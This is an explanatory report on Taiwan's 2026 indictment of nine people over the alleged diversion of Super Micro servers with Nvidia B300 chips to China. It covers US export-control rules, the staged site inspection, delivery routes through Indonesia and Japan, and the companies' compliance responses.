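# Taiwan's investigation into the smuggling of Nvidia AI servers to China

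## The case in outline and the export rules behind it

In 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged nine people over the alleged smuggling of AI servers to China. An AI server is a computer with several graphics processors that data centres use to train and run artificial intelligence models. These servers came from Super Micro Computer Inc. (Super Micro), a California manufacturer, and contained Nvidia processors that cannot be sold to China without a US licence. The case became public on 21 May, when prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to buy servers in Taiwan and send them to China on false export declarations, as the Associated Press reported in *Taiwan prosecutors investigate 3 people over Nvidia chip smuggling to China* (2026). By the end of July seven people were in custody, the last of them a manager at Nvidia. On 24 August prosecutors charged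 the Nvidia manager, two sales managers at Super Micro and six others. They allege that the group obtained 130 servers by pretending that the machines would stay in Taiwan, that 74 of them reached Chinese customers, and that customs officers stopped the other 56, according to the Taipei Times. No trial date or verdict had become public by early December 2026.

The case has nine defendants, though some reports, including Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), count only the eight who face charges over the exports themselves. Those charges are for document forgery and breach of trust, the Taiwanese offence of harming someone whose affairs one manages. According to the Taipei Times, the ninth is a defendant in a related matter, the alleged siphoning of money from a distributor involved in the sale. The nine do not include the man prosecutors describe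 as the real head of the company that bought the servers, who was still a fugitive in August.

Nvidia disputes the case against its manager. Its representatives told Taiwanese political officials that they disagreed with the charges and that he should not be under investigation, and the officials replied that they had no role in the matter, according to a Bloomberg report of 15 November cited in *Nvidia pressed Taiwan over indicted manager* (Constantin, 2026). The company said its own inquiry had found "no indication that our employee knew of the alleged diversion effort". Diversion is the transfer of controlled goods to a user or place other than the one declared. On 4 December, Nvidia notified the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it would file a quarterly report late. It disclosed in the same notice that it was checking again whether some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan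 had complied with US rules, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan*, in the newsletter Second Order (TKN, 2026). The Japanese news agency Kyodo thought this review might be connected with the Keelung case, according to *엔비디아 대만 법인 직원 등 AI칩 中 밀수출로 기소돼* (정, 2026).

### AI servers and the B300

A graphics processor is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed them to draw images, but they also suit training neural networks, because training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. A large model does not fit on one processor, so manufacturers mount several on a board inside a server, with very fast links between them, and data centres connect many of these servers.

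The B300 is part of Blackwell Ultra, the improved version of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Each processor has up to 288 gigabytes of fast memory, and the standard B300 server holds eight processors. At eight per server, the 130 servers contained 1,040 processors, and the 74 that allegedly reached China contained 592.

News reports mix up servers and the chips inside them. The Associated Press, in *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), described the servers as graphics processing units "known as 'B300'", which might lead a reader to think that 74 chips, rather than 74 servers, had gone missing. The charges concern B300 servers, but some photo captions in the Taiwanese press label the machines GB300, a different product in which Nvidia combines Blackwell processors with central processors of its own design, usually with 72 graphics processors to a rack.

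These machines are also hard to run in secret. Each draws about 14 kilowatts under load, so 130 would need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. A buyer who intends to run them needs a room with that much power, and an inspector can check whether the room exists.

Chinese buyers want the B300 because it is far more powerful than any chip Nvidia is allowed to sell them. A B300 performs roughly 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a common format in AI. The H200, from the previous generation, performs about 1,980 trillion, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to fit under earlier limits, performs about 296 trillion. A Chinese developer would need about fifteen H20s to match the raw computing speed of one B300. They would use more electricity and space, and passing data between them would slow the work.

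The alleged profits suggest what that difference is worth. Prosecutors put the unlawful gain on the 74 servers at US$21,205,531, or about US$287,000 a server, according to the Central News Agency report *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026). No court has tested that figure, but a margin that large would be hard to explain if buyers in China had an easy legal alternative.

### What Washington restricts

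American export control works mainly through licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods defined by their technical characteristics, and the regulations set out the destinations for which each item needs a licence before export. The "ban" on selling advanced chips to China described in news reports is shorthand for a licence requirement, under which the bureau presumes it will refuse applications for the most capable chips.

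The limits on AI chips date from 2022. That August the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the A100 and H100, then its best data-centre processors, to China. In October the bureau issued a general rule covering chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower connections put them outside the rule. In January 2023 the bureau extended the controls to Macau. Hong Kong was already covered because the regulations had treated it as part of China since the end of 2020. The Keelung prosecutors were referring to these controls when they said in May that the suspects knew of US limits on exports to mainland China, Macau and Hong Kong.

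In October 2023 the bureau closed the gap that had allowed exports of the A800 and H800 to China. It replaced the test of connection speed with one of total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, and a further test, of performance per unit of chip area, catches some chips with lower scores. The H200 scores about 1,980 × 8, or a little under 16,000. The B300 scores at least 4,500 × 8, or 36,000, and more on its 4-bit arithmetic, which the rule uses when it gives the higher result. The 2023 revision also covered companies that have their headquarters in China, or whose ultimate parent does, even when they take delivery elsewhere, so a Chinese firm cannot escape the rule by buying through a foreign subsidiary.

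The H20 scores only about 2,400, and for a time Nvidia could sell it freely in China. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence for that chip too, then allowed some sales to resume later that year, according to the Associated Press. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 the bureau replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Sellers must meet conditions, including independent testing of the chips in the United States.

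The H200, with a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes a second, passes both tests. The B300, at about 8,000, fails both by a wide margin. Engadget's *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers*, published in August 2026, described the easing as one for "previous-generation products like H200 chips". There has been no comparable easing for the B300. On 7 December 2026, 정, relaying Kyodo, still listed it among the chips whose export to China the US government strictly limits. The easing probably makes smuggling older chips less profitable, but it doesn't change the reward for diverting the newest ones.

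### How an American rule reaches a sale in Taiwan

US export controls can affect a Taiwanese trader because they apply to American goods even after they leave the United States. Sending those goods from one foreign country to another can also need a US licence. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends the controls to some goods made entirely abroad. It covers a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Washington used a version of the rule in 2020 to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from foreign chipmakers, and in October 2022 it wrote a new version for advanced computing.

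A B300 server in a Taiwanese warehouse can need a licence from Washington to be shipped out of Keelung, even if neither the server nor its seller has ever been in the United States. If a factory in Taiwan made the server's processors, it used American machinery and design software, which makes the processors direct products of American technology. Their performance is above the licensing threshold, and a computer that contains them falls under a corresponding entry on the control list. The exporter therefore needs a licence once it knows that the server is going to China or to a company with its headquarters there. Under the regulations, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that this is so and deliberately ignoring warning signs.

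Some Blackwell chips fall under American export controls because they are made in the United States. According to Engadget, Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes them in Phoenix, Arizona, and ships them to Taiwan for packaging before final assembly. Reports of the Keelung case do not give the origin of the processors in the 130 servers, but it makes little difference to the licence requirement.

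A sale to a Taiwanese company for use in Taiwan does not trigger the China licence requirement. The same server can therefore be lawful or unlawful to sell, depending on who will operate it and where. The seller learns this from the operator, called the end user, mostly through documents the end user supplies. If those documents are false, the seller may not realise that it needs a licence. This is why Nvidia and Super Micro check buyers and inspect sites, and why so much of the Keelung case concerns what people wrote on forms and said during a visit to a data centre.

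The United States has jurisdiction over the goods, but Taiwanese prosecutors can only bring charges under Taiwan's own statutes, so the defendants are charged with forgery and breach of trust.

### The companies and the people

All nine defendants are individuals. The companies were each part of the chain through which the servers passed or were supposed to pass.

Nvidia designed the processors and had to approve the order. Super Micro built the servers and sold them through Albatron (青雲), a Taiwanese distributor listed on the local stock market, to Flying Tiger (飛虎), which declared itself the end user. Flying Tiger claimed it would install the machines in space rented from Chief Telecom (是方), a data centre operator. The case also involves two smaller firms, Chance See and Long Wins (長頴). Chance See is a customs broker, a business that ordinarily prepares and files export declarations for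 the owner of the goods. Long Wins is a trading company whose head allegedly joined the inspection of the Chief Telecom site.

Super Micro told the Associated Press that its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities led to the arrests of two people, whom it called former employees.

Taiwanese prosecutors publish only surnames, and three of the surnames in this case each belong to more than one person. Most of the full names come from 葉 (2026), *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查*, an account of the indictment on the Taiwanese news site ETtoday. The full name of Super Micro's Wang comes from SETN's *美超微案風暴擴大⋯輝達也爆內鬼！涉偷渡「高階AI伺服器赴中」遭收押* (2026). The Taiwanese defendants' given names are transliterated, and other spellings may be in use.

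| Short name | Full name | Position | Proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang of Nvidia | Chang Teng-lung (張登隆) | Manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch | Charged in Taiwan |
| Steven Chang | Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | Super Micro | Charged in the United States |
| Chen Min-yen | Chen Min-yen (陳旻諺) | General manager of Flying Tiger | Charged in Taiwan |
| The fugitive Chen | 陳○傑 (one character withheld in the press) | Alleged real head of Flying Tiger | Wanted in Taiwan as of August 2026 |
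| Wang of Super Micro | Wang Hsiang-yi (王祥懿) | Senior sales manager at Super Micro's Taiwan unit | Charged in Taiwan |
| Wang of Long Wins | Wang Kai-ping (王凱平) | Alleged real head of Long Wins | Charged in Taiwan |

The two Changs are the easiest to confuse because both worked for American technology companies and both face accusations over Super Micro servers. Nothing in the reports connects them. The Central News Agency calls Chang of Nvidia a senior partner manager, while ETtoday calls him a senior sales manager. The prosecutors' spokesman, Chen Po-wen, is another Chen. Surname and employer are enough to identify most of the remaining defendants, among them Lin of Super Micro, Lu of Albatron and Tsai of Chief Telecom.

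### Timeline

The 2025 dates below are for the alleged scheme and come from 葉's account of the prosecutors' findings. The dates of the 2026 searches and detentions come from a second ETtoday report by 葉, *快訊／走私輝達晶片到中港澳 青雲主管、美超微2業務羈押禁見* (2026), AsiaOne's *Taiwan detains Nvidia employee in Super Micro probe, Taiwan media says* (2026) and CNA's *輝達晶片伺服器銷中案第3波搜索 輝達經理遭收押* (2026). The US case concerns other servers, which allegedly went to China through Thailand.

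| Date | Taiwan case | US case |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Flying Tiger's managers allegedly take control of a company in Japan as a staging point | |
| July 2025 | They allegedly begin to recruit help at Super Micro, Albatron and Chief Telecom | |
| 8 September 2025 | Chen Min-yen allegedly completes a statement naming Flying Tiger as end user and Taiwan as the place of installation | |
| 10 September 2025 | Nvidia and Super Micro staff inspect the Chief Telecom site | |
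| March 2026 | | US authorities charge a Super Micro senior vice president and two others associated with the company |
| 21 May 2026 | Prosecutors announce an investigation of three people | |
| 29–30 June 2026 | Investigators search the premises of Super Micro, Albatron and Chief Telecom; a court orders the detention of Lin and Wang of Super Micro and Lu of Albatron | |
| 24 July 2026 | Investigators search the home and workplace of Chang of Nvidia | |
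| 28 July 2026 | CNA reports that a court has approved his detention, which brings the number in custody to seven | |
| 24 August 2026 | Prosecutors charge nine people | |
| 15 November 2026 | Bloomberg reports that Nvidia has disputed the charges against Chang with Taiwanese officials | |

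## Checking the buyer and the installation site

A buyer of B300 servers in Taiwan had to satisfy both Nvidia and Super Micro before Super Micro would release the goods. It had to be on Nvidia's whitelist of customers approved to buy its restricted products. It also had to declare in writing who would operate the servers and for what purpose, and promise not to resell them. If the order was large, employees of both companies had to visit the place where the servers would run. Flying Tiger got through every stage. Prosecutors have explained how it allegedly did so, except for how it got onto the whitelist.

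### The whitelist

Flying Tiger got its place on the whitelist "through undisclosed means", according to Focus Taiwan's summary of the prosecutors' statement. It is also unclear when this happened. Focus Taiwan's account suggests that the company already had its approval in February 2025, when its managers allegedly set out to resell servers for profit. 王 seems to put the approval later, after the managers had taken control of the Japanese company that they allegedly meant to use as a staging point. The order matters for judging Nvidia's review. If the managers already controlled the Japanese company at the time of the review, a search for their other businesses might have found it. Otherwise, only a later re-examination could have done so.

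Reports of the case do not give the criteria Nvidia applied in 2025, but some facts about Flying Tiger should have raised questions under almost any criteria. The company traded in servers, so operating 130 of them would have been a different business. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has long told exporters to be wary when a product does not fit what the buyer does. Flying Tiger's general manager allegedly did not really run the company, and a reviewer who does not find out who controls a company knows little about the buyer.

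Prosecutors allege that Chang of Nvidia hid both Flying Tiger's lack of funds and the fact that the payments came from Chinese companies, according to 王. The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) puts the price of a B300 server in China at around US$1 million, close to double the American price. At a little over half a million dollars each, 130 servers would have cost more than US$65 million. Nvidia could have asked Flying Tiger for accounts showing that it could pay this itself, or for the name of the lender or customer providing the money.

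### The declaration and the order through Albatron

An end-user statement, such as the one Chen Min-yen allegedly completed on 8 September 2025, does not show a seller whether it is true. It is still useful because the buyer must give details that somebody can check, such as an address and a number of machines, and because it makes a lie easier to prosecute.

Reports differ on the promise that went with it. Focus Taiwan and 王 describe a flat ban on resale. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, relaying an account of the indictment by the trade newspaper Digitimes, describes a promise not to re-export the servers or sell them to sanctioned parties, such as customers in China. The flat ban is much easier to police because any sale is a breach, so a seller who finds a server missing does not need to know where it went. Under the narrower promise,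 the buyer could say it had sold the server to another Taiwanese company, and the seller would have to find the new owner before it could show a breach.

Flying Tiger ordered through Albatron, the distributor. Manufacturers often sell this way because the distributor takes on the risk that a small customer will not pay, and the manufacturer collects from a company it already knows. But this gives the manufacturer less reason to look into the customer's finances. The arrangement kept Super Micro from examining where Flying Tiger's money came from, according to the Digitimes account, which the news site Domino Theory also cites.

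Albatron was better placed to see where the money came from, but its chief executive, Lu, is among the defendants. Prosecutors allege that when the first buyer could not pay, Lu referred Flying Tiger to another buyer in China. Super Micro could have relied less on Lu by requiring the end user's payment records with the distributor's order and having its own finance staff compare the payer's name with the name on the end-user declaration.

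### The visit to Chief Telecom

The threshold for an inspection appears to have been an order of eight or more servers. 王 gives the prosecutors' wording as "達8台以上", and in Taiwanese legal usage "以上" includes the number before it, a convention written into the Criminal Code. The Next Web and Tom's Hardware also report eight or more, but Focus Taiwan and the Associated Press report more than eight, probably because English writers often translate "以上" as "more than". An order for 130 servers needed an inspection on either reading.

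The rule required sales staff and technicians from both Nvidia and Super Micro to visit the site and verify the intended use. They went to Chief Telecom on 10 September 2025, two days after the end-user statement. Prosecutors allege that the visit was staged. According to The Next Web, Chang of Nvidia and one of the two Super Micro defendants took "unsuspecting" colleagues to the data centre and concealed that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space there.

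Accounts differ on what the visitors saw as proof of the space. Prosecutors allege that Flying Tiger used a quotation from Chief Telecom in place of a lease. 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* instead describes a fictitious lease and a sham data-centre operation. If the quotation account is correct, the inspection should have failed on the paperwork alone, because a quotation is only an offer of a price and a careful reader would have seen that Flying Tiger had not yet rented anything. A forged lease could fool a careful reader, who would have to ask Chief Telecom whether it had signed the document.

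Chief Telecom's site also lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers. Prosecutors say the defendants knew this and hid it. According to 王, Chang then e-mailed senior Nvidia staff that the verification was complete and asked them to approve the order. After Nvidia approved it, Super Micro agreed to the sale. Nvidia disputes the case against Chang, and no court has yet ruled on what he knew.

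### What 130 servers would have needed

Judging a site's electricity supply takes a short calculation, because nobody can do it by looking at a room. Nvidia's DGX B300 server, which has eight B300 processors, draws about 14 kilowatts and is 10 rack units tall, according to the company's data sheet. A rack unit is 1.75 inches, and a standard data-centre cabinet, or rack, holds about 42 of them. Reports do not identify the Super Micro model in the case, but Super Micro's air-cooled B300 server is eight units tall, holds the same eight processors and needs roughly the same power.

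At 14 kW each, 130 servers draw about 1.8 megawatts, and the building must remove almost all of it as heat. If cooling and electrical losses add 30 to 50 per cent, a plausible range for a commercial data centre, the site needs 2.4 to 2.7 megawatts in total.

The height comes to 130 × 10 = 1,300 rack units. Four servers fit in a rack, so 33 racks would hold them all, which is not a very large room. The harder question is how much power each rack can supply. Four servers draw 56 kilowatts, while racks of ordinary office and web servers commonly draw less than 10. In a building with weaker supplies the servers have to be spread over more racks:

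| Power available per rack | B300 servers per rack | Racks needed for 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | None | Cannot run them |
| 15 kW | 1 | 130 |
| 30 kW | 2 | 65 |
| 45 kW | 3 | 44 |
| 60 kW | 4 | 33 |

A visitor could see 33 empty racks and correctly conclude that the servers would fit, even if the room lacked the power to run even one. Reports of the indictment do not say how much power Chief Telecom had available for Flying Tiger, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. They also do not say whether the visiting technicians did the power calculation, or what figures their hosts gave them.

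The buyer's network arrangements can be checked in a similar way. A data centre that rents out computing power needs fast lines to its customers, and servers that work together on one model also need a dense network among themselves. A B300 server normally has eight fast ports for this, one for each graphics processor, so 130 servers would have 1,040. The switches and cables to connect them cost millions of dollars and often take months to arrive, so a buyer who planned to start work soon after delivery would have ordered them already.

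In May 2025, four months before the visit to Chief Telecom, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance that listed warning signs for exporters. One was a data centre that could not show it had the power, cooling and space to run the chips it was buying.

### Evidence from outside the sale

An independent reviewer would have wanted documents from people who had no part in the deal, especially at Chief Telecom, where one of the project managers, Tsai, is a defendant. A reviewer who asked the host's representative on the day would have been asking someone who was allegedly helping the buyer. The company's finance department or the electricity supplier could have given a more reliable answer.

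| Question | Document to request | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the buyer rented the space? | Signed lease with rack numbers and start date, and proof of the deposit | Chief Telecom's legal or finance staff |
| Can the site power the servers? | Power allocation for each rack, and the building's contracted capacity and existing load | The electricity supplier and an outside engineer |
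| Can the site connect them? | Network design, and orders for switches and outside lines | The equipment vendors and the telecoms carrier |
| Can the buyer pay? | Audited accounts, bank statements and any loan agreement | The auditor and the bank |
| Who controls the buyer? | Share register and a list of the owners' other companies | Company registries in Taiwan and abroad |
| Who will use the computing power? | Customer contracts or an internal project plan | The named customers |

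A real operator would already have most of these documents, since it could not run the machines without a lease or a power supply. The question about customers is harder, because a legitimate start-up might buy servers before it has signed any customers. A missing contract would therefore be a reason to ask more questions rather than to refuse the sale.

A reviewer would also have wanted a list of everyone at the inspection, with their employers and roles. Someone reading it might have asked why the head of Long Wins, a separate trading company, was allegedly needed at an end user's data centre.

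### Release in three stages

Focus Taiwan reports that Super Micro delivered the 130 servers in three stages, first two, then 64, then another 64. Staged delivery can be a check in itself, because the seller can confirm that the first machines are running where they should be before it sends more.

By the time the third stage began, Chief Telecom should have been hosting 66 servers with a combined draw of up to 924 kilowatts. An engineer could have checked the draw on a power meter, and someone could have compared the serial numbers in the racks with those on the delivery notes. According to prosecutors, the two Chens obtained the second batch by giving Super Micro's Taiwan branch another false statement. The branch appears to have accepted a document when it could have asked to see two working servers. The inspection that prosecutors describe took place before any delivery, when the space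 was still empty.

A seller can still be deceived on a return visit. In the separate US case, defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers. A seller has a much better chance of noticing a dummy by testing whether it draws 14 kilowatts or runs a program on request, since a dummy does neither.

### Inspectors with a stake in the sale

Nvidia and Super Micro gave the inspection to people who already knew the customer and the product, including the sales staff. The people who decide whether the order can go ahead therefore work for companies that earn money if it does, which can affect the result even if nobody is corrupt. A salesman who has spent months on an order worth tens of millions of dollars has a strong incentive to accept a quotation and assume that the lease will follow. He will certainly lose the sale if he refuses the customer, whereas the harm from approving a bad one falls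 mostly on others and may never be discovered.

Prosecutors allege that during the second stage of delivery, Wang of Super Micro hinted to his colleague Lin that he knew the servers from Lin's order were going to China, according to 王. Lin allegedly agreed to give Wang a share of the proceeds to keep the matter secret. If this is true, a Super Micro employee outside the original arrangement discovered the diversion while the last 64 servers could still have been stopped, and took money instead of reporting it to the compliance department.

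Having two companies at the inspection gave less protection than it might seem. Suppose, for illustration, that each company's inspector would miss a bad site one time in ten. If they work independently, both will miss it one time in a hundred. If one relies on the other, or if the same people arrange the visit for both, the chance that both miss it stays near one in ten. If the leading representatives of both companies are complicit, the site passes every time, and the approval gives headquarters no information. Prosecutors describe something close to this last situation, with honest colleagues present but dependent on what the others showed them.

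Banks and auditors deal with this problem by separating the person who wants the transaction from the person who approves it. Here that would mean an inspector who reports to the compliance department, is not chosen by the sales team, and is paid the same whether or not the order goes through. The approver would also receive the lease and the power figures themselves, because a manager who sees only a conclusion cannot tell a thorough inspection from a false report of one. According to prosecutors, Chang told senior staff at Nvidia by e-mail that the checks were done.

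### Weak controls or dishonest insiders

Prosecutors blame the insiders, saying the defendants were "fully aware" that Nvidia and Super Micro had "rigorous internal control procedures", the Taipei Times (2026) reported. The Digitimes account likewise described a system that was "defeated from the inside". This view has considerable support, since the defendants include people at the chip designer, the server maker, the distributor, the buyer, the data centre and the customs broker, and few commercial procedures would work against so many people acting together to defeat them.

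But the prosecutors have a legal reason to see the companies this way. In a breach of trust case, the employer is the injured party, so it helps the prosecutors if the employer had good rules that the employee broke. They do not have to show that the rules could not have been better, and their description should not be read as an assessment of that.

Domino Theory has questioned how effective Nvidia's compliance system is, given how many Taiwanese companies were involved and how much money was at stake. The site also noted that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taiwan in May 2026 that he hoped Super Micro would improve its compliance. "Ultimately, Supermicro has to run their own company," he said. Eight months before Huang's remarks, Chang, an Nvidia employee, had allegedly vouched for the Chief Telecom site.

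Nvidia's defence of Chang makes it harder to blame only dishonest insiders. If he had knowingly lied about the site, the company could say he got around a sound procedure. But its inquiry suggests he did not know the site was inadequate, which would mean that a manager acting in good faith helped to approve an underpowered site for a buyer without enough money. Insiders at Super Micro and Chief Telecom could have deceived him, but then Nvidia's procedure would have depended on the word of people who wanted the sale.

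If the allegations are true, insiders helped a false report reach the people who approved the order. The procedure also looks badly designed, because a report was enough for approval. Someone outside the sale could have confirmed the missing lease, the power shortage and the source of the money, probably within a few days and at little cost compared with an order of this size. It is unclear how well the checks worked in general, because neither company has said how many buyers it turned away, and one failure that the authorities happened to uncover cannot show how many others there were or how many attempts the checks stopped.

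### What the companies have changed

Super Micro's known response has mostly been to dismiss employees. A few days before the August indictment, it disclosed that it had dismissed several after an internal investigation, which Tom's Hardware connects with the American smuggling case rather than the Taiwanese one. The investigation found no current senior officers involved, according to the Taiwanese news service Sun Media. Dismissing employees who broke the rules does not change who inspects installation sites, and the reports do not describe a new inspection procedure.

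In July 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Nvidia had removed more than half of the Asian customers on its list of approved AI chip buyers. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company stepped up its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and that excluded firms can reapply if they make changes. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia also sent inspectors into the field and telephoned customers to check whether their businesses were genuine.

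News of the cut came out on 14 July, ten days before investigators searched Chang's home and workplace, so the timing does not fit well with The Next Web's later description of it as Nvidia's "answer" to the Taiwan case. Constantin attributes the cut to pressure from Washington. *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half* (Wang, Digitimes, 2026) describes a new internal whitelist that replaced earlier authorisations, so the list Flying Tiger joined in or before 2025 was presumably an older and looser version.

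Losing so many customers in one review suggests that the old standard was too low, although some of the excluded firms may have been honest companies with poor paperwork. It is unclear whether the new review would have caught Flying Tiger. A telephone call would have reached people ready to vouch for the business. A field inspector from outside the Taiwan sales office might have done better, especially if they had asked about the site's electricity supply.

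A shorter list also helps only if suppliers keep to it. Nvidia says it cut off Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, in 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported US$787 million of Nvidia chips afterwards, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Import figures alone do not show who sold the chips or whether the sales were unlawful. They do suggest that customers may still get Nvidia's products after Nvidia stops dealing with them, since server makers and distributors handle much of the trade.

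*Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia told foreign cloud companies that at least 51 per cent of their revenue must come from outside China. This addresses a different problem from the one in Keelung, because a Chinese customer can rent computing power from a foreign data centre without moving the servers. But Nvidia has to look at a customer's accounts to apply the test, and doing that would have been useful with Flying Tiger.

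Later that month, Nvidia told Dell, Super Micro and other server makers to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reported. Data centres in those countries now need US export licences to receive Nvidia's AI processors. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* reported that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. For sales to those four countries, which do not include Taiwan, the US government will now examine the buyer as well as the companies that profit from the sale.

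## Tracing the 130 servers and the money

The prosecutors' figures account for every one of the 130 servers. Flying Tiger allegedly arranged three sales to buyers in China, of two, 64 and 64 machines, and managed to ship all of the first two sales and a small part of the third. Focus Taiwan reported the numbers sale by sale and the Associated Press reported them route by route. Together they give this count:

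| Sale | Servers | Through Indonesia | Directly to China | Through Japan and Hong Kong | Never left Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2 + 64 = 66 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 64 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 56 |
| Total | 130 | 50 | 16 | 8 | 56 |

Focus Taiwan reports that 50 of the first 66 servers went through Indonesia, which is consistent with the Associated Press's report that 16 went directly to China. But both agencies relied on the prosecutors' statement, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the figures. The table combines the first two sales because nobody has reported which route the two servers from the first sale took. According to Focus Taiwan, those two reached China in the same three batches as the 64 from the second sale, so they may have stayed in Taiwan for a while after Flying Tiger received them.

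In May, Super Micro and the Taiwanese press both put the number of servers stopped in Taiwan at 50, according to Asia Times, but the August indictment gives 56. Investigators may have found another six later, or counted differently. The 50 servers seized in May are separate from the 50 that went through Indonesia.

Investigators can examine the 56 servers they hold, but must rely on records and testimony for the other 74. Manufacturers give each server a serial number, so investigators could identify the missing ones by removing the seized machines from Super Micro's delivery list. A search of Chief Telecom's racks could then prove that the missing servers were not there. To show that they reached China, prosecutors need evidence from the journey or from the buyers, such as freight records, messages or payments.

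### How each sale found its buyer

According to 葉, the two Chens allegedly learned of a Chinese buyer who wanted high-end AI servers and in July 2025 began recruiting the people who could get the order approved. Lin of Super Micro allegedly told them how his company reviewed such orders, so they could prepare the documents in advance, and helped them ask Chang of Nvidia for an allocation, a share of the limited supply.

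That buyer then failed to pay. Flying Tiger had already received its first two servers when Lu of Albatron allegedly referred it to another Chinese company.

The second sale allegedly came about through the two Wangs. According to Focus Taiwan, Wang of Long Wins heard about the servers from Wang of Super Micro, then gave Lu details of another Chinese buyer. It is unclear when the two Wangs spoke. Wang of Long Wins allegedly attended the inspection at Chief Telecom on 10 September 2025, before Super Micro had delivered anything. If he already knew about the servers by then, that would help explain his attendance, and the second buyer may already have been under consideration while Nvidia was still reviewing the order. Otherwise, prosecutors will need another explanation for why he was there.

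News accounts of the indictment do not explain who found the buyer for the third sale or whether that buyer was one of the earlier customers.

Both known introductions went through Lu. Distributors normally look for customers, but Albatron had sold these servers for an end user that had promised to keep them in Taiwan and so had no need for a customer in China. Anyone at Albatron who read Lu's correspondence and knew of the promise would have had good reason to stop the next delivery. The correspondence would have been stronger evidence than anything an inspector could find at the site, because it concerned the resale itself.

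### What is known of the buyers

The buyers' names come from an article in the Taiwanese magazine Mirror Weekly, which SETN carried on 2 September. It identified them as Leading, a Chinese company, and Shanghai Yuanxi (上海元浠). It also named three people as the companies' contacts for Taiwan and reported that the Keelung prosecutors had put them on a wanted list. The agency reports of the indictment mention only one fugitive, the alleged head of Flying Tiger.

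Even if the names are right, the companies may not be the ones using the servers. A company that orders through intermediaries in Taiwan could be a data-centre operator or a trader that resells the machines. The Mirror Weekly article does not match either company to a particular sale.

The article also alleges that the group used hosting in Taiwan as a cover, replaced the servers with lower-grade computers and then moved the real ones through third countries. The agency reports do not mention this. If it happened, an inspector who only counted the machines at the data centre, without checking serial numbers or power draw, could have missed the swap.

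Other reports make larger claims about who was behind the purchases. In July, TechNews' *美中台三方勾結！具中共軍方背景金主主導走私輝達晶片三年狂撈百億* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese media report that a female financier with links to the Chinese military had worked with Taiwanese gangsters and technology executives and made NT$10 billion over three years. This amount is about fifteen times the sum in the indictment. The three-year period doesn't fit well either, since the alleged scheme began in February 2025 and was over by May 2026. The report may have mixed this case with others, or investigators may have had suspicions they could not support by August.

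A second Mirror Weekly article on SETN attributes the scheme to the "system" of China's State Council, the country's cabinet, which allegedly tempted the Taiwanese executives with money, and presents this as the prosecutors' finding. But a few days later SETN reported that investigators were still looking into whether Chinese officials were involved, which suggests they had not reached a conclusion. The narrower claim that Chinese companies supplied the money is better supported, because 王 attributes it directly to the prosecutors.

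### The Japanese route and the larger Indonesian one

Bloomberg published the first public account of a route on 27 May, six days after the case became known. *Taiwan Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Via Japan*, by Hawkins and Wu, cited people familiar with the matter who said that at least one shipment had cleared Taiwanese customs and gone to China through Japan. According to Asia Times' summary, the shipment went from Japan to Hong Kong, and investigators only suspected that mainland China was its final destination. Officers had stopped a second shipment before it left Taiwan.

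The August indictment supports Bloomberg's account of the route, alleging that eight servers went to Japan, then Hong Kong, then the mainland. Bloomberg described "at least one shipment", which left open the possibility of more. The indictment also alleges that some of the defendants set up a company in Japan that helped move the servers, the Associated Press reported, although 葉 describes them as taking control of a company there.

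Only eight of the 74 servers that allegedly reached China, or 11 per cent, went through Japan. Another 68 per cent went through Indonesia, and the remaining 22 per cent went directly. Perfect enforcement in Japan would therefore have stopped only those eight, although reports in May that Taiwan had broken up a smuggling ring based on a Japanese route might have led readers to conclude that Japanese customs was the weak point.

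The reason is probably that the investigation started with the third sale. The servers seized in May and the eight that had already left through Japan all came from that sale, and the seized servers' export papers named a country in Northeast Asia as the destination. The most readily available documents therefore pointed to Japan. The first two sales had used other routes, which investigators would have had to reconstruct from older records. They did not search Super Micro, Albatron and Chief Telecom until the end of June.

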